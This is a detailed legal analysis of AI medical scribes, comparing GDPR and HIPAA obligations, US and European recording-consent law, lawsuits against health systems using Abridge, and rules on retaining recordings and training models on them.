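| Necessity | Doctors could type or dictate instead. A four-month pilot will test whether the scribe saves time without making notes worse. |
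| Risk: a false or incomplete note | Likelihood: possible. Harm: severe. The software will show the existing allergy list beside the draft, and doctors will confirm allergies, drugs and diagnoses separately. Auditors will compare sampled notes with the audio. |
| Risk: recording the wrong person | Likelihood: possible. Harm: moderate. Doctors will switch the scribe off after each patient and remove irrelevant remarks about relatives. |
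| Risk: a note in the wrong chart | Likelihood: possible. Harm: severe. The software will block saving unless the patient in the draft matches the open record. |
| Risk: a leak or misuse by a supplier | Likelihood: low. Harm: severe. The hospital will require two-factor login, European hosting and a contractual ban on reuse. |
| Decision | Proceed with the pilot if the data protection officer agrees, and review the audit before expanding it. |

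The vendor can supply facts for this document, but the controller has to complete it. Accurx, for example, provides a template with the product details filled in and leaves the practice to state the legal basis, what it will tell patients and whether it could achieve the same outcome another way.

Accurx also fills in the risk ratings, which a hospital should be slower to accept. It rates the likelihood of harm from an inaccurate transcript as remote and the overall risk as low. Besides controls built into the product, the main safeguard it lists is that a clinician reviews the text after the software prompts them to. That safeguard failed in the penicillin case. NHS England lists automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, among the risks of scribes. To keep notes out of the wrong record, Accurx relies on an automatic check that the two patients match. This is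 better protection because it works even when the doctor is in a hurry.

If a high risk remains after the planned measures, Article 36 requires the hospital to consult its data protection regulator before it starts processing the data. HIPAA has no similar requirement.

### Security and breaches

Article 32 of the GDPR directly requires both the hospital and the vendor to have security that suits the risk. It mentions encryption, recovery after an incident and regular testing, but has no detailed list of safeguards like the one in HIPAA's Security Rule. In England, the NHS adds some detail by requiring suppliers to comply with its Data Security and Protection Toolkit and hold certification under Cyber Essentials, a government-backed security scheme.

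The GDPR's time limits for reporting a breach are much shorter than HIPAA's. Under Article 33, the hospital has 72 hours after becoming aware of a breach to tell the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk to patients is high, Article 34 requires the hospital to tell them too, without undue delay. The vendor must alert the hospital without undue delay, and the EDPB generally treats the hospital as aware once the vendor has alerted it. The GDPR sets no fixed deadline for the vendor, so the hospital would do well to put one in the contract.

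Pasting a clinical note into a free chatbot can be a personal data breach under the GDPR. In August 2024 the Dutch data protection authority warned of such breaches and gave the example of a GP practice employee who had entered patients' medical data into a chatbot. A false statement in a note is not such a breach, because it does not involve a security failure.

### American hosts

HIPAA does not prohibit American hospitals from storing patient information abroad. The GDPR restricts transfers of personal data out of Europe, which is awkward for hospitals there because many of the largest cloud and AI companies are American.

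The easiest route is the EU–US Data Privacy Framework, under which the European Commission accepts that certified American companies protect data adequately. The EU's General Court upheld the framework in September 2025 against a challenge by the French politician Philippe Latombe, who appealed. The CJEU struck down two earlier arrangements, in 2015 and 2020, so a careful hospital would have a fallback, usually standard contractual clauses approved by the Commission. A hospital or vendor that sends data under these clauses must also assess whether American surveillance law would undermine them.

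Many vendors avoid most of this by keeping the data in Europe. Accurx states that it stores and handles all personal data from its scribe within the EU. But if a separate company's engineers in the United States can open the files remotely, the EDPB regards that as a transfer too. A hospital should therefore ask where the vendor's support staff work and who employs them.

Britain has its own arrangement with the United States, which extends the EU framework. The 2025 Act also changed the British test for approving other countries. Their protection must be "not materially lower" than Britain's, whereas EU law requires it to be "essentially equivalent" to the EU's. It is hard to say how much this will matter in practice. The Commission evidently did not consider the change serious enough to withdraw its own approval of data flows to the UK, which it renewed in December 2025.

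### A diagnosis nobody made

Suppose a second patient mentions that her mother has diabetes. The scribe lists diabetes among the patient's own conditions, and the doctor signs the note. As the last section explained, this error doesn't violate HIPAA. Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR, however, requires personal data to be accurate, and the hospital must take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay. The hospital has this duty even before the patient complains, and Article 5(2) requires it to show that it complied.

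One wrong note probably doesn't prove an infringement. The words "every reasonable step" suggest that a hospital has a good defence if it tested the tool, trained its doctors, audited their notes and corrected the error promptly, and a poor one if it let doctors sign thousands of drafts unread. NHS England expects organisations to review a scribe's statistical accuracy (how often its output is correct), but distinguishes this from the legal duty to keep personal data accurate. The two differ because a scribe that records 99% of diagnoses correctly still leaves some patients with false records.

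An on-screen warning such as "please review this draft" is unlikely to satisfy the GDPR's accuracy principle. In a 2024 report on ChatGPT, an EDPB taskforce concluded that telling users about unreliable output helps with transparency but does not meet that principle. The comparison is imperfect because nobody checks a public chatbot's answers before users see them, but a hospital that relied on such a warning would still be taking a risk.

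Article 16 gives the patient the right to have the false diagnosis corrected. The hospital has one month to respond and can take two more if the request is complex, so the longest wait is about the same as under HIPAA. Under Article 18, the patient can also demand that the hospital restrict its use of the disputed information while it investigates. According to NHS England, the hospital must not delete the data in the meantime. If the recording still exists, this preserves the best evidence of what the patient said, but the request will come too late if the product deletes audio within minutes.

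Disputes about diagnoses are often hard because a diagnosis is partly an opinion. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) advises that a misdiagnosis should usually stay in the record alongside the later finding, since the record accurately shows what the doctor thought at the time. That reason does not apply to a diagnosis the AI hallucinated, because no doctor ever reached it. But the hospital may have trouble telling the two apart when both appear above a doctor's signature, which is a good reason to follow NHS England's suggestion to mark notes written with a scribe's help. If a colleague has already ordered tests because of the false entry, the hospital should keep a record of that entry to explain the tests.

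Correcting the sentence in the note may leave other copies of the mistake. The scribe may have attached a diagnostic code for diabetes or drafted a letter to the patient's GP. Article 19 requires the hospital to report the correction to everyone it disclosed the data to, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. If the hospital still has a recording in which the doctor misspoke, NHS England does not expect anyone to alter the audio. The hospital should record that the statement was wrong, so that a later summary does not repeat it.

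In the penicillin case, the right to rectification, like its American counterpart, helps only if the patient spots the error in time. The duty to prevent inaccurate records offers more protection, because the hospital must act without being asked.

### Is a signed draft an automated decision?

Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), it applies only when a decision about an individual rests solely on automated processing and has a legal or otherwise significant effect on that person. NHS England concludes that the right does not apply to AI scribes, because they help professionals write documents but do not make decisions about care. That is probably correct for an ordinary note, but the reasoning is incomplete.

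The difficulty comes from the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as the SCHUFA case. A lender refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held about her and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its business partners made the actual decisions.

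The CJEU held that SCHUFA itself made an automated decision under Article 22 by producing the score, if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, the court noted that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court's concern about circumvention. If the score counted only as preparation, there would be a gap in protection, because the decision would be the lender's alone, and the lender, unlike the agency, could not explain the score.

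A doctor who signs a note without reading it looks a little like that lender. The doctor is formally in charge, but the software determined the result, and the hospital probably cannot explain why the model wrote what it did. The colleague who prescribes penicillin also relies heavily on a line the software wrote.

A credit score, however, predicts how someone will behave, and the lender uses it to answer yes or no, whereas "No known allergies" is a statement of fact that the colleague considers together with the infection, the patient's age and the other drugs. The first doctor also heard the patient mention penicillin, while a bank employee has no similar first-hand knowledge to compare with a score. An ordinary signed note therefore very likely falls outside Article 22, and one that the doctor has properly read clearly does. Carelessness makes the second condition easier to meet, but the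 note is still not a decision about treatment.

Other outputs are closer to SCHUFA. If the tool also rates how urgent a referral is, and booking staff almost always follow its rating, that rating decides how long the patient waits. The EU regulators' guidelines on automated decisions, which predate the judgment, require meaningful human oversight by someone with the authority and competence to change the result. A clerk who cannot overrule the rating would not meet this standard. Records of how often staff change the tool's output would help a hospital defend itself, although a low rate of changes could mean either that nobody checks or that the tool is good.

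A hospital that fell under Article 22 could make automated decisions based on health data only with the patient's explicit consent or under a law serving a substantial public interest. The health care exception that hospitals normally rely on would not be enough. The hospital would also have to give patients meaningful information about the logic involved, which it may not be able to get from its vendor.

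In Britain, the 2025 Act replaced Article 22 with new Articles 22A to 22D, which loosen the rules on automated decisions but keep tight limits on those that use health data. Under these articles, a decision counts as automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. NHS England's information governance guidance uses a narrower definition, decisions made "without any human involvement". Signing without reading might therefore count as human involvement under the guidance but not under the Act.

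### Fines and compensation

Regulators can fine a controller or processor up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for failures such as a missing DPIA, a defective contract or poor security. The maximum doubles to €20 million or 4% for violations of the basic principles, patients' rights or the transfer rules. Accuracy is one of the basic principles, so a hospital that tolerates false notes could in theory face the higher maximum. The British limits are £8.7 million or 2% and £17.5 million or 4%. Actual fines are usually far lower, and each EU country can decide whether its regulators may fine public bodies.

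Vendors can be fined too. In March 2025 the ICO fined Advanced, a software company serving the NHS, £3.07 million for security failings before a ransomware attack that affected 79,404 people. It was the first time the ICO had fined a processor.

Patients can also claim compensation themselves, which HIPAA does not allow. Article 82 covers financial loss and non-material harm such as distress. The CJEU has held that a claimant must show an infringement, damage and a causal link, but that the damage need not meet any threshold of seriousness (C-300/21). The English Court of Appeal also rejected such a threshold in 2025, in *Farley v Paymaster*. A patient who learns that a vendor leaked the recording might therefore recover compensation for a well-founded fear of misuse, even if nobody has misused it.

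The patient who reacts to the penicillin might also use Article 82, arguing that the hospital failed to take reasonable steps to keep the record accurate and that this failure led to the injury. The burden of proof makes this claim attractive. In a negligence claim the patient usually has to prove that someone was at fault, whereas under Article 82 a controller that has infringed the GDPR escapes liability only if it proves that it was "not in any way responsible" for the event causing the damage. Courts might resist using data protection law to decide a dispute that is really about medical care, and the argument appears untested for AI-drafted notes.

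Such a claim would be more likely to succeed against the hospital than against the vendor. A processor is liable only if it breached a duty that the GDPR places on processors or acted outside the controller's lawful instructions. A vendor whose scribe keeps the data secure but writes a false sentence may have done neither. If the hospital and the vendor are both liable, each owes the patient the full amount, and whichever pays can recover the other's share.

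### The Digital Omnibus

The European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR on 19 November 2025 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The proposal would narrow the definition of personal data and rewrite Article 22. Organisations would have to report only high-risk breaches to the regulator, within 96 hours.

None of these changes is law. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, announced its agreed negotiating position on 21 October 2026 in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports that the Council wants to keep the existing definition of personal data and replace the Commission's single EU portal for reporting incidents with national ones. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights group EDRi, found that an earlier Council text appeared to have removed the rewrite of Article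 22.

The Council cannot start negotiating with the European Parliament until the Parliament has a position, and the Parliament's internal talks have stalled. In December 2026, *Digital Omnibus*, from the Swedish employers' federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reported a pause after a split within the European People's Party, the Parliament's largest group. A hospital buying an AI scribe now should plan around the current GDPR. Any changes will not apply in Britain unless the UK Parliament adopts something similar.

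### HIPAA and the GDPR compared

| | HIPAA | GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Covered entities and business associates | Almost any organisation handling personal data |
| Basis for using a scribe | Treatment, payment or operations | One basis from Article 6 and one exception from Article 9 |
| Vendor contract | BAA; audit rights are optional | Article 28 contract; audit rights are compulsory |
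| Subcontractors | The vendor chooses them | The hospital must authorise them |
| Assessment before use | Security risk analysis | Security assessment, and a DPIA where the risk is high |
| Breach reporting | Up to 60 days for each notice, longer to HHS for small breaches | 72 hours to the regulator; patients without undue delay if the risk is high |
| Storage abroad | No general restriction | Approved country or safeguards such as standard clauses |
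| Accurate notes | No general duty | Basic principle |
| Correction | 60 days, plus 30 | One month, plus two |
| Automated decisions | No equivalent rule | Article 22; Articles 22A to 22D in the UK |
| Compensation | No right to sue under HIPAA | Article 82 |

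## Must the patient agree to be recorded?

In about three-quarters of American states, recording law requires only the doctor's consent, not the patient's. In the others, including California and Pennsylvania, a clinic that records a consultation without telling the patient may owe damages even if the note is accurate and the audio never leaks. Recording rules also vary between European countries, although they share a data protection law.

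### Three kinds of permission

When someone in a hospital says "the patient consented", they may mean to treatment, to the use of data or to recording, and different rules apply to each. Consent to treatment lets the doctor examine and treat the patient. The patient may give it by holding out an arm for a blood test or by signing a form before surgery. A data protection basis lets the hospital use the patient's information, and under HIPAA and the GDPR it usually exists whether or not the patient agrees. The rules on consent to recording come from wiretap and eavesdropping laws, which legislators mostly wrote with telephones and hidden microphones in mind.

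The doctor in the penicillin case may need the patient's permission to record, even though the patient came to the clinic willingly and HIPAA lets the hospital send the conversation to its vendor. *Navigating AI in Mental Health Care and Psychotherapy* notes that state laws may add requirements, and HIPAA overrides those laws only where the two conflict. A hospital can comply with both by asking the patient, so a sound business associate agreement does not defeat a claim about secret recording.

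### One party or everyone

The federal Wiretap Act prohibits intentionally intercepting private conversations, but it lets people record conversations they take part in. It also lets an outsider record if one participant has agreed in advance. The Act therefore lets a doctor turn on an AI scribe without the patient's agreement, unless the purpose of the recording is to commit a crime or a tort (a civil wrong).

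States can be stricter. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Dear doctor* counts 39 states and the District of Columbia where one party's consent is enough, and 11 states that require everyone's. *All About AI Scribes*, from the law firm McDermott, puts the second group at more than a dozen. The counts differ partly because some states fit neither group. Oregon lets one party record a phone call but generally requires anyone recording a face-to-face conversation to inform the others, and Nevada's rules are roughly the reverse. A clinic that offers both office and video visits may need to check the rules for each.

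All-party states also differ on what counts as consent. Massachusetts prohibits secret recording, so a patient who knows about the recording has little basis for a complaint. In Washington State, a person obtains consent by announcing the recording to everyone in a reasonably effective way, as long as the announcement is also recorded. Section 632 of California's Penal Code requires the consent of all parties to a "confidential communication", a term that almost certainly covers a conversation in an examination room.

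New York is a one-party consent state, where recording a conversation is felony eavesdropping only if no party to it has consented. CHCANYS, the state's association of community health centres, found no New York law or regulation specific to ambient tools in its *Summary of Research Related to Use of Ambient Intelligence Tools* (2026). Under recording law, a doctor there could therefore use an ambient scribe without telling the patient, though professional rules or the hospital's own policy may still require the doctor to do so.

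One-party consent works only while the consenting person is part of the conversation. Suppose the doctor leaves the room, the phone keeps recording, and the patient talks privately with her husband. Neither of them agreed to be recorded, so the recording could be unlawful even in New York. The hospital's best defence would be that nobody meant to record the couple, since the federal act covers only intentional interception. Lawyers have begun to call this problem "bycatching". In Haynes Boone's *Kreick in Law360* (2026), the health lawyer Jennifer Kreick described the cases as still in their early stages.

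### Three lawsuits over one scribe

Patients have brought three proposed class actions against health systems in California and Pennsylvania that use a scribe from Abridge. The account below is based on the patients' allegations. No court appears to have ruled on the substance of any of the cases by early December 2026.

Jose Saucedo sued Sharp HealthCare in San Diego in November 2025, alleging that it had recorded his appointment without his consent. De Marco reports in *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent* that Saucedo learned of the recording only when he read the notes from his July appointment. When he complained, the clinic allegedly apologised, confirmed the recording and told him that the file might stay on the vendor's servers for about a month. His lawyers estimate that Sharp may have recorded more than 100,000 patients.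 He wants damages, corrections to medical records and an order stopping Sharp from using the recording tool without proper consent. Sharp declined to comment on the litigation.

Saucedo also alleges that Abridge's software automatically wrote in patients' charts that they "were advised" of the recording and had "consented". If that is true, Sharp has lost what might have been its best evidence, because a sentence that appears in every note cannot show that anyone asked a particular patient. It would also be a false statement above a clinician's signature, like "no known allergies" in the penicillin case. This error should be easier to catch, since the clinician knows whether the patient was asked.

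In April 2026, two patients of Sutter Health and one of MemorialCare sued in the federal court for the Northern District of California. Their complaint, *Washington v. Sutter Health* (Potter Handy, 2026), alleges that the health systems had no standard procedure or script for getting consent and no reliable light or sound to show when the Abridge app was recording. The plaintiffs propose a nationwide class and a California subclass, both of which include patients recorded after they had refused. They give few details of their own visits. They allege only "upon information and belief" that Abridge's staff could review recordings or use them to improve its models, meaning that their lawyers believe this but cannot yet prove it.

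Alston & Bird notes that the alleged violation in *Washington* includes both the recording itself and what happened to the data later. A hospital could therefore lose even if its vendor handled every file as promised.

The newest suit is in Pennsylvania, where the wiretap law generally requires everyone's consent. O'Brien (2026), in *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office*, reported in November that patients were using that law to challenge health care providers' use of AI. The case concerns Allegheny Health Network, its parent company Highmark Health and Abridge's scribe. Another November suit, against Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio, is mainly about the vendor's alleged use of recordings to improve its products, according to Van Alstin (2026), in *Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model*. The next section covers that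 issue.

### What patients can claim and how hospitals can answer

These laws attract class actions because patients can claim a fixed sum without proving that the recording cost them anything.

| Law | Fixed sum | Alternative or addition |
|---|---|---|
| California Penal Code, section 637.2 | $5,000 per violation | Three times actual damages, if greater |
| California's Confidentiality of Medical Information Act (CMIA) | $1,000 | Actual damages as well |
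| Federal Wiretap Act | $10,000, or $100 for each day of violation if greater | Actual damages plus the violator's profits, if greater |
| Pennsylvania's wiretap law | $1,000, or $100 for each day of violation if greater | Actual damages, if greater; punitive damages possible |

At $5,000 each, 100,000 patients could claim $500 million from Sharp. A court might award far less, but a hospital's board would have to consider that figure when deciding whether to settle.

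Section 632 gives the California plaintiffs their most straightforward claim. It applies even to people who record their own conversations, so the doctor's consent is not enough. The hospital needs to show that the patient agreed, or that the patient had no reasonable expectation of an unrecorded conversation. Notice can be enough. In *Kearney v. Salomon Smith Barney* (2006), the California Supreme Court explained that a business does not violate the section if it tells callers at the outset that it will record them. It is much less certain whether a waiting room poster or a line on page six of an intake form would be enough for an intimate consultation.

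A hospital might also argue that the case cannot proceed as a class action. If some doctors asked for consent and others forgot, a court would have to examine each visit separately. This probably explains why Potter Handy stressed the lack of a system-wide procedure so heavily, since it would affect every patient alike. A uniform consent procedure would give a hospital a better defence on the merits, but would also make it easier for patients to sue as a group if the procedure proved inadequate.

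The CMIA claim looks weaker. The plaintiffs in both California cases argue that a clinic needs the patient's written authorisation before it sends medical information to an outside company. But the act has an exception for companies that process medical data or provide other administrative services for a health care provider, and a scribe vendor has a good argument that it fits. The $1,000 award is also hard to get. In a 2014 case about a stolen computer that held the records of some four million Sutter patients, a California appeals court held that the plaintiffs had to show that someone had actually viewed their information.

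Because the doctor agreed to the recording, the patients' federal claim fails under the one-party rule unless the recording was made to commit a crime or tort. Inside Class Actions' *Court Dismisses Federal Wiretap Claim Premised on Crime-Tort Exception, Rejects Aiding-and-Abetting Liability* (2026) describes a March ruling on that exception in *Nichols v. PeaceHealth*, a case about tracking software on a health system's website. The court held that the exception applies only if the defendant intercepted the communication specifically to commit a separate wrong, and that the federal wiretap act creates no liability for "procuring" an interception by someone else. Both holdings would favor a hospital that records visits to write notes.

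Other judges have been more receptive to patients in website cases. Law360's *Veradigm Can't Shake Suit Over Patient Portal Data Tracking* reports that an Illinois federal judge let federal and state wiretap claims proceed against a health technology company accused of sending patients' information to Google. Federal judges in Pennsylvania have recently ruled both ways. In February 2026, one dismissed wiretap claims against Penn Highlands Healthcare for now because the patients had not described their harm specifically enough, as Hanson (2026) reports in *Pa. Health Network Escapes Wiretapping Suit, For Now*. Another let a similar claim against Warren General Hospital go ahead, according to Law360's *Pa. Hospital Must Face Bulk Of Website Pixel Tracking Row*. These cases are imperfect guides to how courts will treat AI scribes. A scribe produces the patient's note, while sending data to Google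 or Meta for advertising does nothing for the patient's care, but a scribe also captures far more intimate information than a list of clicks.

### Is the vendor listening in?

Unlike a dictation machine, an AI scribe sends the patient's words to a company that the patient may not know exists. The main unsettled question in these cases is whether the law treats that company as a third party to the conversation or as the equivalent of a dictation machine. Most of the debate over this has been in California's courts.

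The dispute concerns section 631 of the Penal Code, which prohibits, among other things, reading or learning the contents of a communication in transit without everyone's consent. The parties to the conversation are exempt. Anyone who "aids, agrees with, employs, or conspires with" a wrongdoer is also liable, so if the vendor listens illegally, the hospital that hired it may be liable too.

Two older California cases are the starting point. In *Rogers v. Ulrich* (1975), a man taped his own phone call and played the tape to others. The court found no violation of section 631 because only a third party can listen secretly. In *Ribas v. Clark* (1985), a woman asked someone to listen in on a call with her ex-husband. The California Supreme Court held that the ex-husband had a claim because she had let an "unannounced second auditor" hear the conversation as it happened.

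Some judges have compared software vendors to the tape recorder in *Rogers*. In *Graham v. Noom* (2021), a company recorded visitors' clicks and keystrokes on a website and stored them for the website's owner. The federal court treated the company as an extension of the owner because the plaintiffs did not allege that the company used the data itself. Other judges ask whether the vendor is *capable* of using the conversation for its own purposes. The court in *Javier v. Assurance IQ* (2023) adopted this test, partly because a separate clause of section 631 already covers the actual use of intercepted information. If a vendor counted as a third party only when it used the information, the clause on listening would be largely redundant.

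Courts have tended to favor the capability test in recent cases about voice AI. In February 2025, in *Ambriz v. Google*, a federal judge in San Francisco refused to dismiss a suit by people who had called companies such as Verizon and Hulu. Google's software listened to their calls, transcribed them and suggested replies to the human agents. The plaintiffs had plausibly alleged that Google was able to train models on the calls, so it did not matter that Google might need its customers' permission first.

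Six months later, in *Taylor v. ConverseNow Technologies* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California reached a similar result. Eliza Taylor phoned a Domino's and gave her name, address and card number to an automated voice, unaware that it belonged to ConverseNow. The company's website said its "self-learning system" improved by processing millions of conversations, and its privacy policy described similar uses. Judge Susan Illston held that these allegations were enough to make ConverseNow a third party. Duane Morris' *Northern District of California Allows CIPA Claims Against AI Pizza Ordering Assistant* (2025) reports that Taylor's section 632 claim also survived.

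Both rulings came at the pleading stage, when a judge must assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. Neither court found that the vendor had broken the law. Plaintiffs can still lose at this stage under the capability test. *Taylor* cites several cases that judges dismissed because the plaintiffs could not point to any use the vendor made of the data other than serving its client. One plaintiff, who had used a chat service at the health system Kaiser, had her first complaint against the software company Salesforce dismissed for this reason. She then alleged in more detail how Salesforce used chats to train its models, and the judge let the case proceed.

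A scribe vendor that advertises that its product learns from every visit is therefore giving future plaintiffs evidence. A contract that forbids the vendor from using recordings for its own purposes should help the hospital under the extension test. It may help less under the capability test, since *Ambriz* suggests that a judge may consider what the vendor could do as well as what it has promised. The safest arrangement would make it technically impossible for the vendor to reuse the audio, for instance by running the software on the hospital's own servers.

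Whether the vendor is only a tool may matter less for an ordinary office visit than the attention it gets suggests. *Ambriz* and *Taylor* were about phone calls. Section 631 fits a video appointment fairly well, but it is debatable whether words spoken across a desk are "in transit" when a phone on that desk picks them up. Section 632 plainly covers face-to-face conversations, and it applies to whoever does the recording. If a doctor secretly records a patient in Los Angeles, the hospital cannot defend itself by proving that its vendor is only a tool. Proving it might even hurt the hospital, because the recording would then be entirely its own.

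### Europe

The GDPR itself rarely requires a hospital to get a patient's consent to use an AI scribe. If the hospital relies on public task as its legal basis and a patient objects, it must stop using the scribe for that patient unless it has compelling grounds to continue. It would struggle to find such grounds when the doctor can type the notes instead. National laws on secrecy and recording may still require the patient's agreement.

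In Germany, Section 201 of the Criminal Code makes it an offence to record another person's private speech without authority, punishable by a fine or up to three years in prison. A valid basis under Article 6 of the GDPR may not protect a doctor who records a patient secretly. Section 203 separately makes it a crime for doctors to reveal patients' secrets, but since 2017 it has allowed them to share what is necessary with outside service providers whom they bind to secrecy. A German practice may therefore need the patient's agreement to record the consultation, but not to use an outside company to process the recording. It is arguable whether a scribe that transcribes speech at once and never stores the audio makes a recording, but getting the patient's agreement avoids the question.

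Article 226-1 of the French Penal Code also protects private speech, but it presumes consent if someone records openly and the other person does not object despite being able to. Keeping the phone in plain view and explaining the recording in a sentence might be enough in France.

Neither Ireland nor the United Kingdom has a general offence of recording a conversation you take part in. The doctor in Leeds still owes the patient a duty of confidentiality. For a patient's own care, British health bodies normally rely on implied consent, which means that the patient knows what will happen to the information and carries on. Consent can't be implied if the patient doesn't know about the scribe, so in practice the doctor has to mention it and accept a refusal. The conversation is much the same as in California, but far less money is at stake.

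The scope of the patient's consent also depends on the stated purpose of the recording. *Using ambient AI in clinical consultations* argues that European law permits hospitals to use transcripts for clinical audit (the systematic review of care against a standard), but it presents this as a policy argument and does not test it. Even if it is right, a German patient who agreed to a recording for today's note has not clearly agreed to let auditors listen to it later. A hospital that keeps a sample of recordings to check the scribe's accuracy, as in the short DPIA in the last section, should tell patients so before the visit begins.

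### What to tell the patient

The California Telehealth Resource Center's *Ambient Listening (AI Scribe) Consent Guide* (2026) tells clinicians to get explicit consent before recording, at every visit and from everyone in the room. Spoken consent is enough, and the clinician should document it in the chart. Section 632 probably requires less, since *Kearney* suggests that a patient who hears a clear announcement and keeps talking has consented. But asking takes a few seconds, and a clear yes leaves much less room to dispute whether the patient agreed.

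Some of the wording in circulation could cause trouble. A sample script published by Physicians Practice (2026) sensibly offers to turn the tool off and take notes by hand. It also tells the patient that "the AI only records medical details we discuss". For a typical scribe this is false: the app records everything, and the software leaves the small talk out of the note. The phrase "secure AI assistant" gives no hint that the audio goes to another company. A patient who said yes to this description could argue that they never agreed to what actually happened. A more accurate version might be:

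> "I'd like to use an app that records our whole conversation. The recording goes to a company called [name], whose software drafts my notes, and I check them. The company deletes it within [number] days. Is that all right with both of you? If not, I'll type the notes myself, and it won't affect your care."

The blanks have to match the hospital's contract. "Both of you" is there because the patient cannot consent for a companion in an all-party state. McDermott advises getting consent from family members and anyone else in the room. In a shared room, the microphone may also pick up the patient in the next bed, who has not consented. The doctor should also ask an interpreter on the phone for consent, and ask again if a relative arrives halfway through. Pausing the app before leaving the room avoids recording the couple while they talk alone.

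If anyone refuses, the doctor should leave the scribe off. If someone changes their mind during the visit, the doctor should stop recording and have the vendor delete what it has already recorded. The hospital therefore needs to know in advance whether the vendor can delete a single file.

Refusals seem to be rare. *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care* cites an evaluation at Kaiser Permanente in California in which fewer than 0.5% of patients refused where clinics had standard ways of notifying them, such as signs or a spoken explanation. Hospitals may therefore lose few recordings by asking honestly. But the figure may understate how many patients would object, because not all of them were asked directly, and anyone who overlooked a sign couldn't refuse. The same article describes other research in which many clinicians were unsure what consent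 they needed.

Few American states have laws specifically requiring clinicians to disclose the use of an AI scribe, according to JUCM's *States Adopt Varied AI Scribe Laws*, but the older recording laws apply regardless. Later sections cover the AI laws and the consent policies that hospitals have adopted.

Finally, after asking, the clinician should document the consent in the chart and name any companions who agreed. The software can provide a checkbox for this but should not tick it automatically. Once the vendor has deleted the audio, the chart entry may be the only remaining evidence of what the patient was told.

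## What may happen to the recording after the note is signed?

Neither HIPAA nor the GDPR specifies how many days a hospital or vendor may keep the recording of a consultation. In practice, that usually depends on the vendor's default settings and the hospital's contract. The contract also largely determines whether the vendor may train its models on the recording. Whether the patient can get a copy depends more on legislation, and a court in Washington State issued one of the first American rulings on this in August 2026.

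### How long the recording lasts

Tandem deletes audio within minutes of processing it, but Microsoft may keep it for up to 90 days. *Using ambient AI in clinical consultations* reports that Gerke and Simon found no common standard for how vendors handle audio, transcripts and notes. Official guidance varies too. Atiku (2026), in *Regulating the drafting fiction*, compared 74 official documents that bear on AI scribes. NHS Scotland wants session data deleted automatically unless there is a legal or operational reason to keep it, while the Canadian province of Manitoba tells clinics to set retention to 30 days.

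Patients may be unable to shorten these periods. The California lawsuit against Sharp HealthCare alleges that the clinic told Jose Saucedo it could not have his audio removed immediately, according to Glacis' *The Sharp HealthCare Complaint*.

HIPAA's six-year retention rule covers compliance documents such as policies and contracts. State laws set separate periods for medical records, and McDermott advises hospitals that keep recordings to check whether the recordings count as part of the medical record. If they do, the hospital may have to keep them for years. Under Article 5(1)(e) of the GDPR, however, a hospital may keep identifiable data only as long as its purpose requires. If the only purpose is to draft a note, that purpose ends at about the time the doctor signs. A hospital that wants to keep the audio longer needs a further purpose, such as auditing the scribe's accuracy, and may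 keep the audio only as long as that purpose requires.

American hospitals seem to prefer early deletion for a different reason. IPCSG's *Digital Exhaust or Digital Gold?* (2025), a prostate cancer support group's summary of an article by Goodman and Morgan in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, reports that most or perhaps all American institutions delete transcripts once the note is final, mainly because they fear malpractice claims. They keep the transcript long enough for the doctor to edit the note but delete it before a patient's lawyer would normally file suit. Hospitals rarely publish their policies, so this account is an informed impression based on conversations among colleagues and in professional networks, not a count of institutions.

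Early deletion protects privacy, since a deleted file can't be stolen, but it also removes the only independent check on the note. Goodman and Morgan describe a hypothetical patient whose back pain is "like fire across the side", hurts to touch and does not get worse with movement. The software's draft note reduces this to musculoskeletal back pain and recommends physical therapy, although the details could suggest shingles without a rash. Once the transcript has been deleted, a later reader of the note cannot see what the software left out.

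*The Ethics of AI Scribes as Epistemic Agents* weighs the value of keeping patients' own words against data minimisation, the risk of cyberattack and the legal exposure if a transcript contradicts the signed note. An injured patient, or a hospital trying to improve its AI scribe, would most want to find such a contradiction.

Keeping the recording for a few weeks, with tightly restricted access, seems a better compromise than deleting it when the note is signed. Suppose the patient in the penicillin case reads the note that evening and objects to "no known allergies". If the audio still exists, the hospital can settle the matter in minutes. Keeping it for thirty days would not help if the colleague prescribed penicillin four months later, but it would give patients who read their notes promptly a chance to prove an error.

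### Training on recordings under HIPAA

A business associate agreement (BAA) generally cannot permit a vendor to use recordings in ways that HIPAA would forbid for the hospital. Using a hospital's recordings to improve the scribe for that same hospital may be permitted, because it arguably serves the hospital's own operations. HIPAA also allows a BAA to permit *data aggregation*, in which a vendor combines information from several customers. The law firm Holland & Hart explains that the analysis must relate to those customers' health care operations, not the vendor's own purposes. A vendor could therefore compare error rates across ten hospitals for their benefit, but it would be much harder to argue that training a general model for sale to an eleventh hospital serves those ten.

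It is easier for vendors to de-identify the recordings first. HHS's *May a HIO de-identify information and then use it* explains that de-identifying information is itself a use of it, so a business associate may do this only if its BAA allows it. HIPAA no longer applies to the de-identified data, so the vendor may use it for any purpose that other laws permit. A hospital that wants to prevent training should therefore check the contract for "de-identify" as well as "train".

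HIPAA recognises two methods, both set out in eCFR's *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*:

- **Safe Harbor.** The organisation removes 18 kinds of identifier, including names, most places smaller than a state, all parts of dates except the year, telephone numbers, medical record numbers and voice prints. It must do this for the patient's relatives, employers and household members too. It must also have no actual knowledge that someone could identify the patient from what remains.
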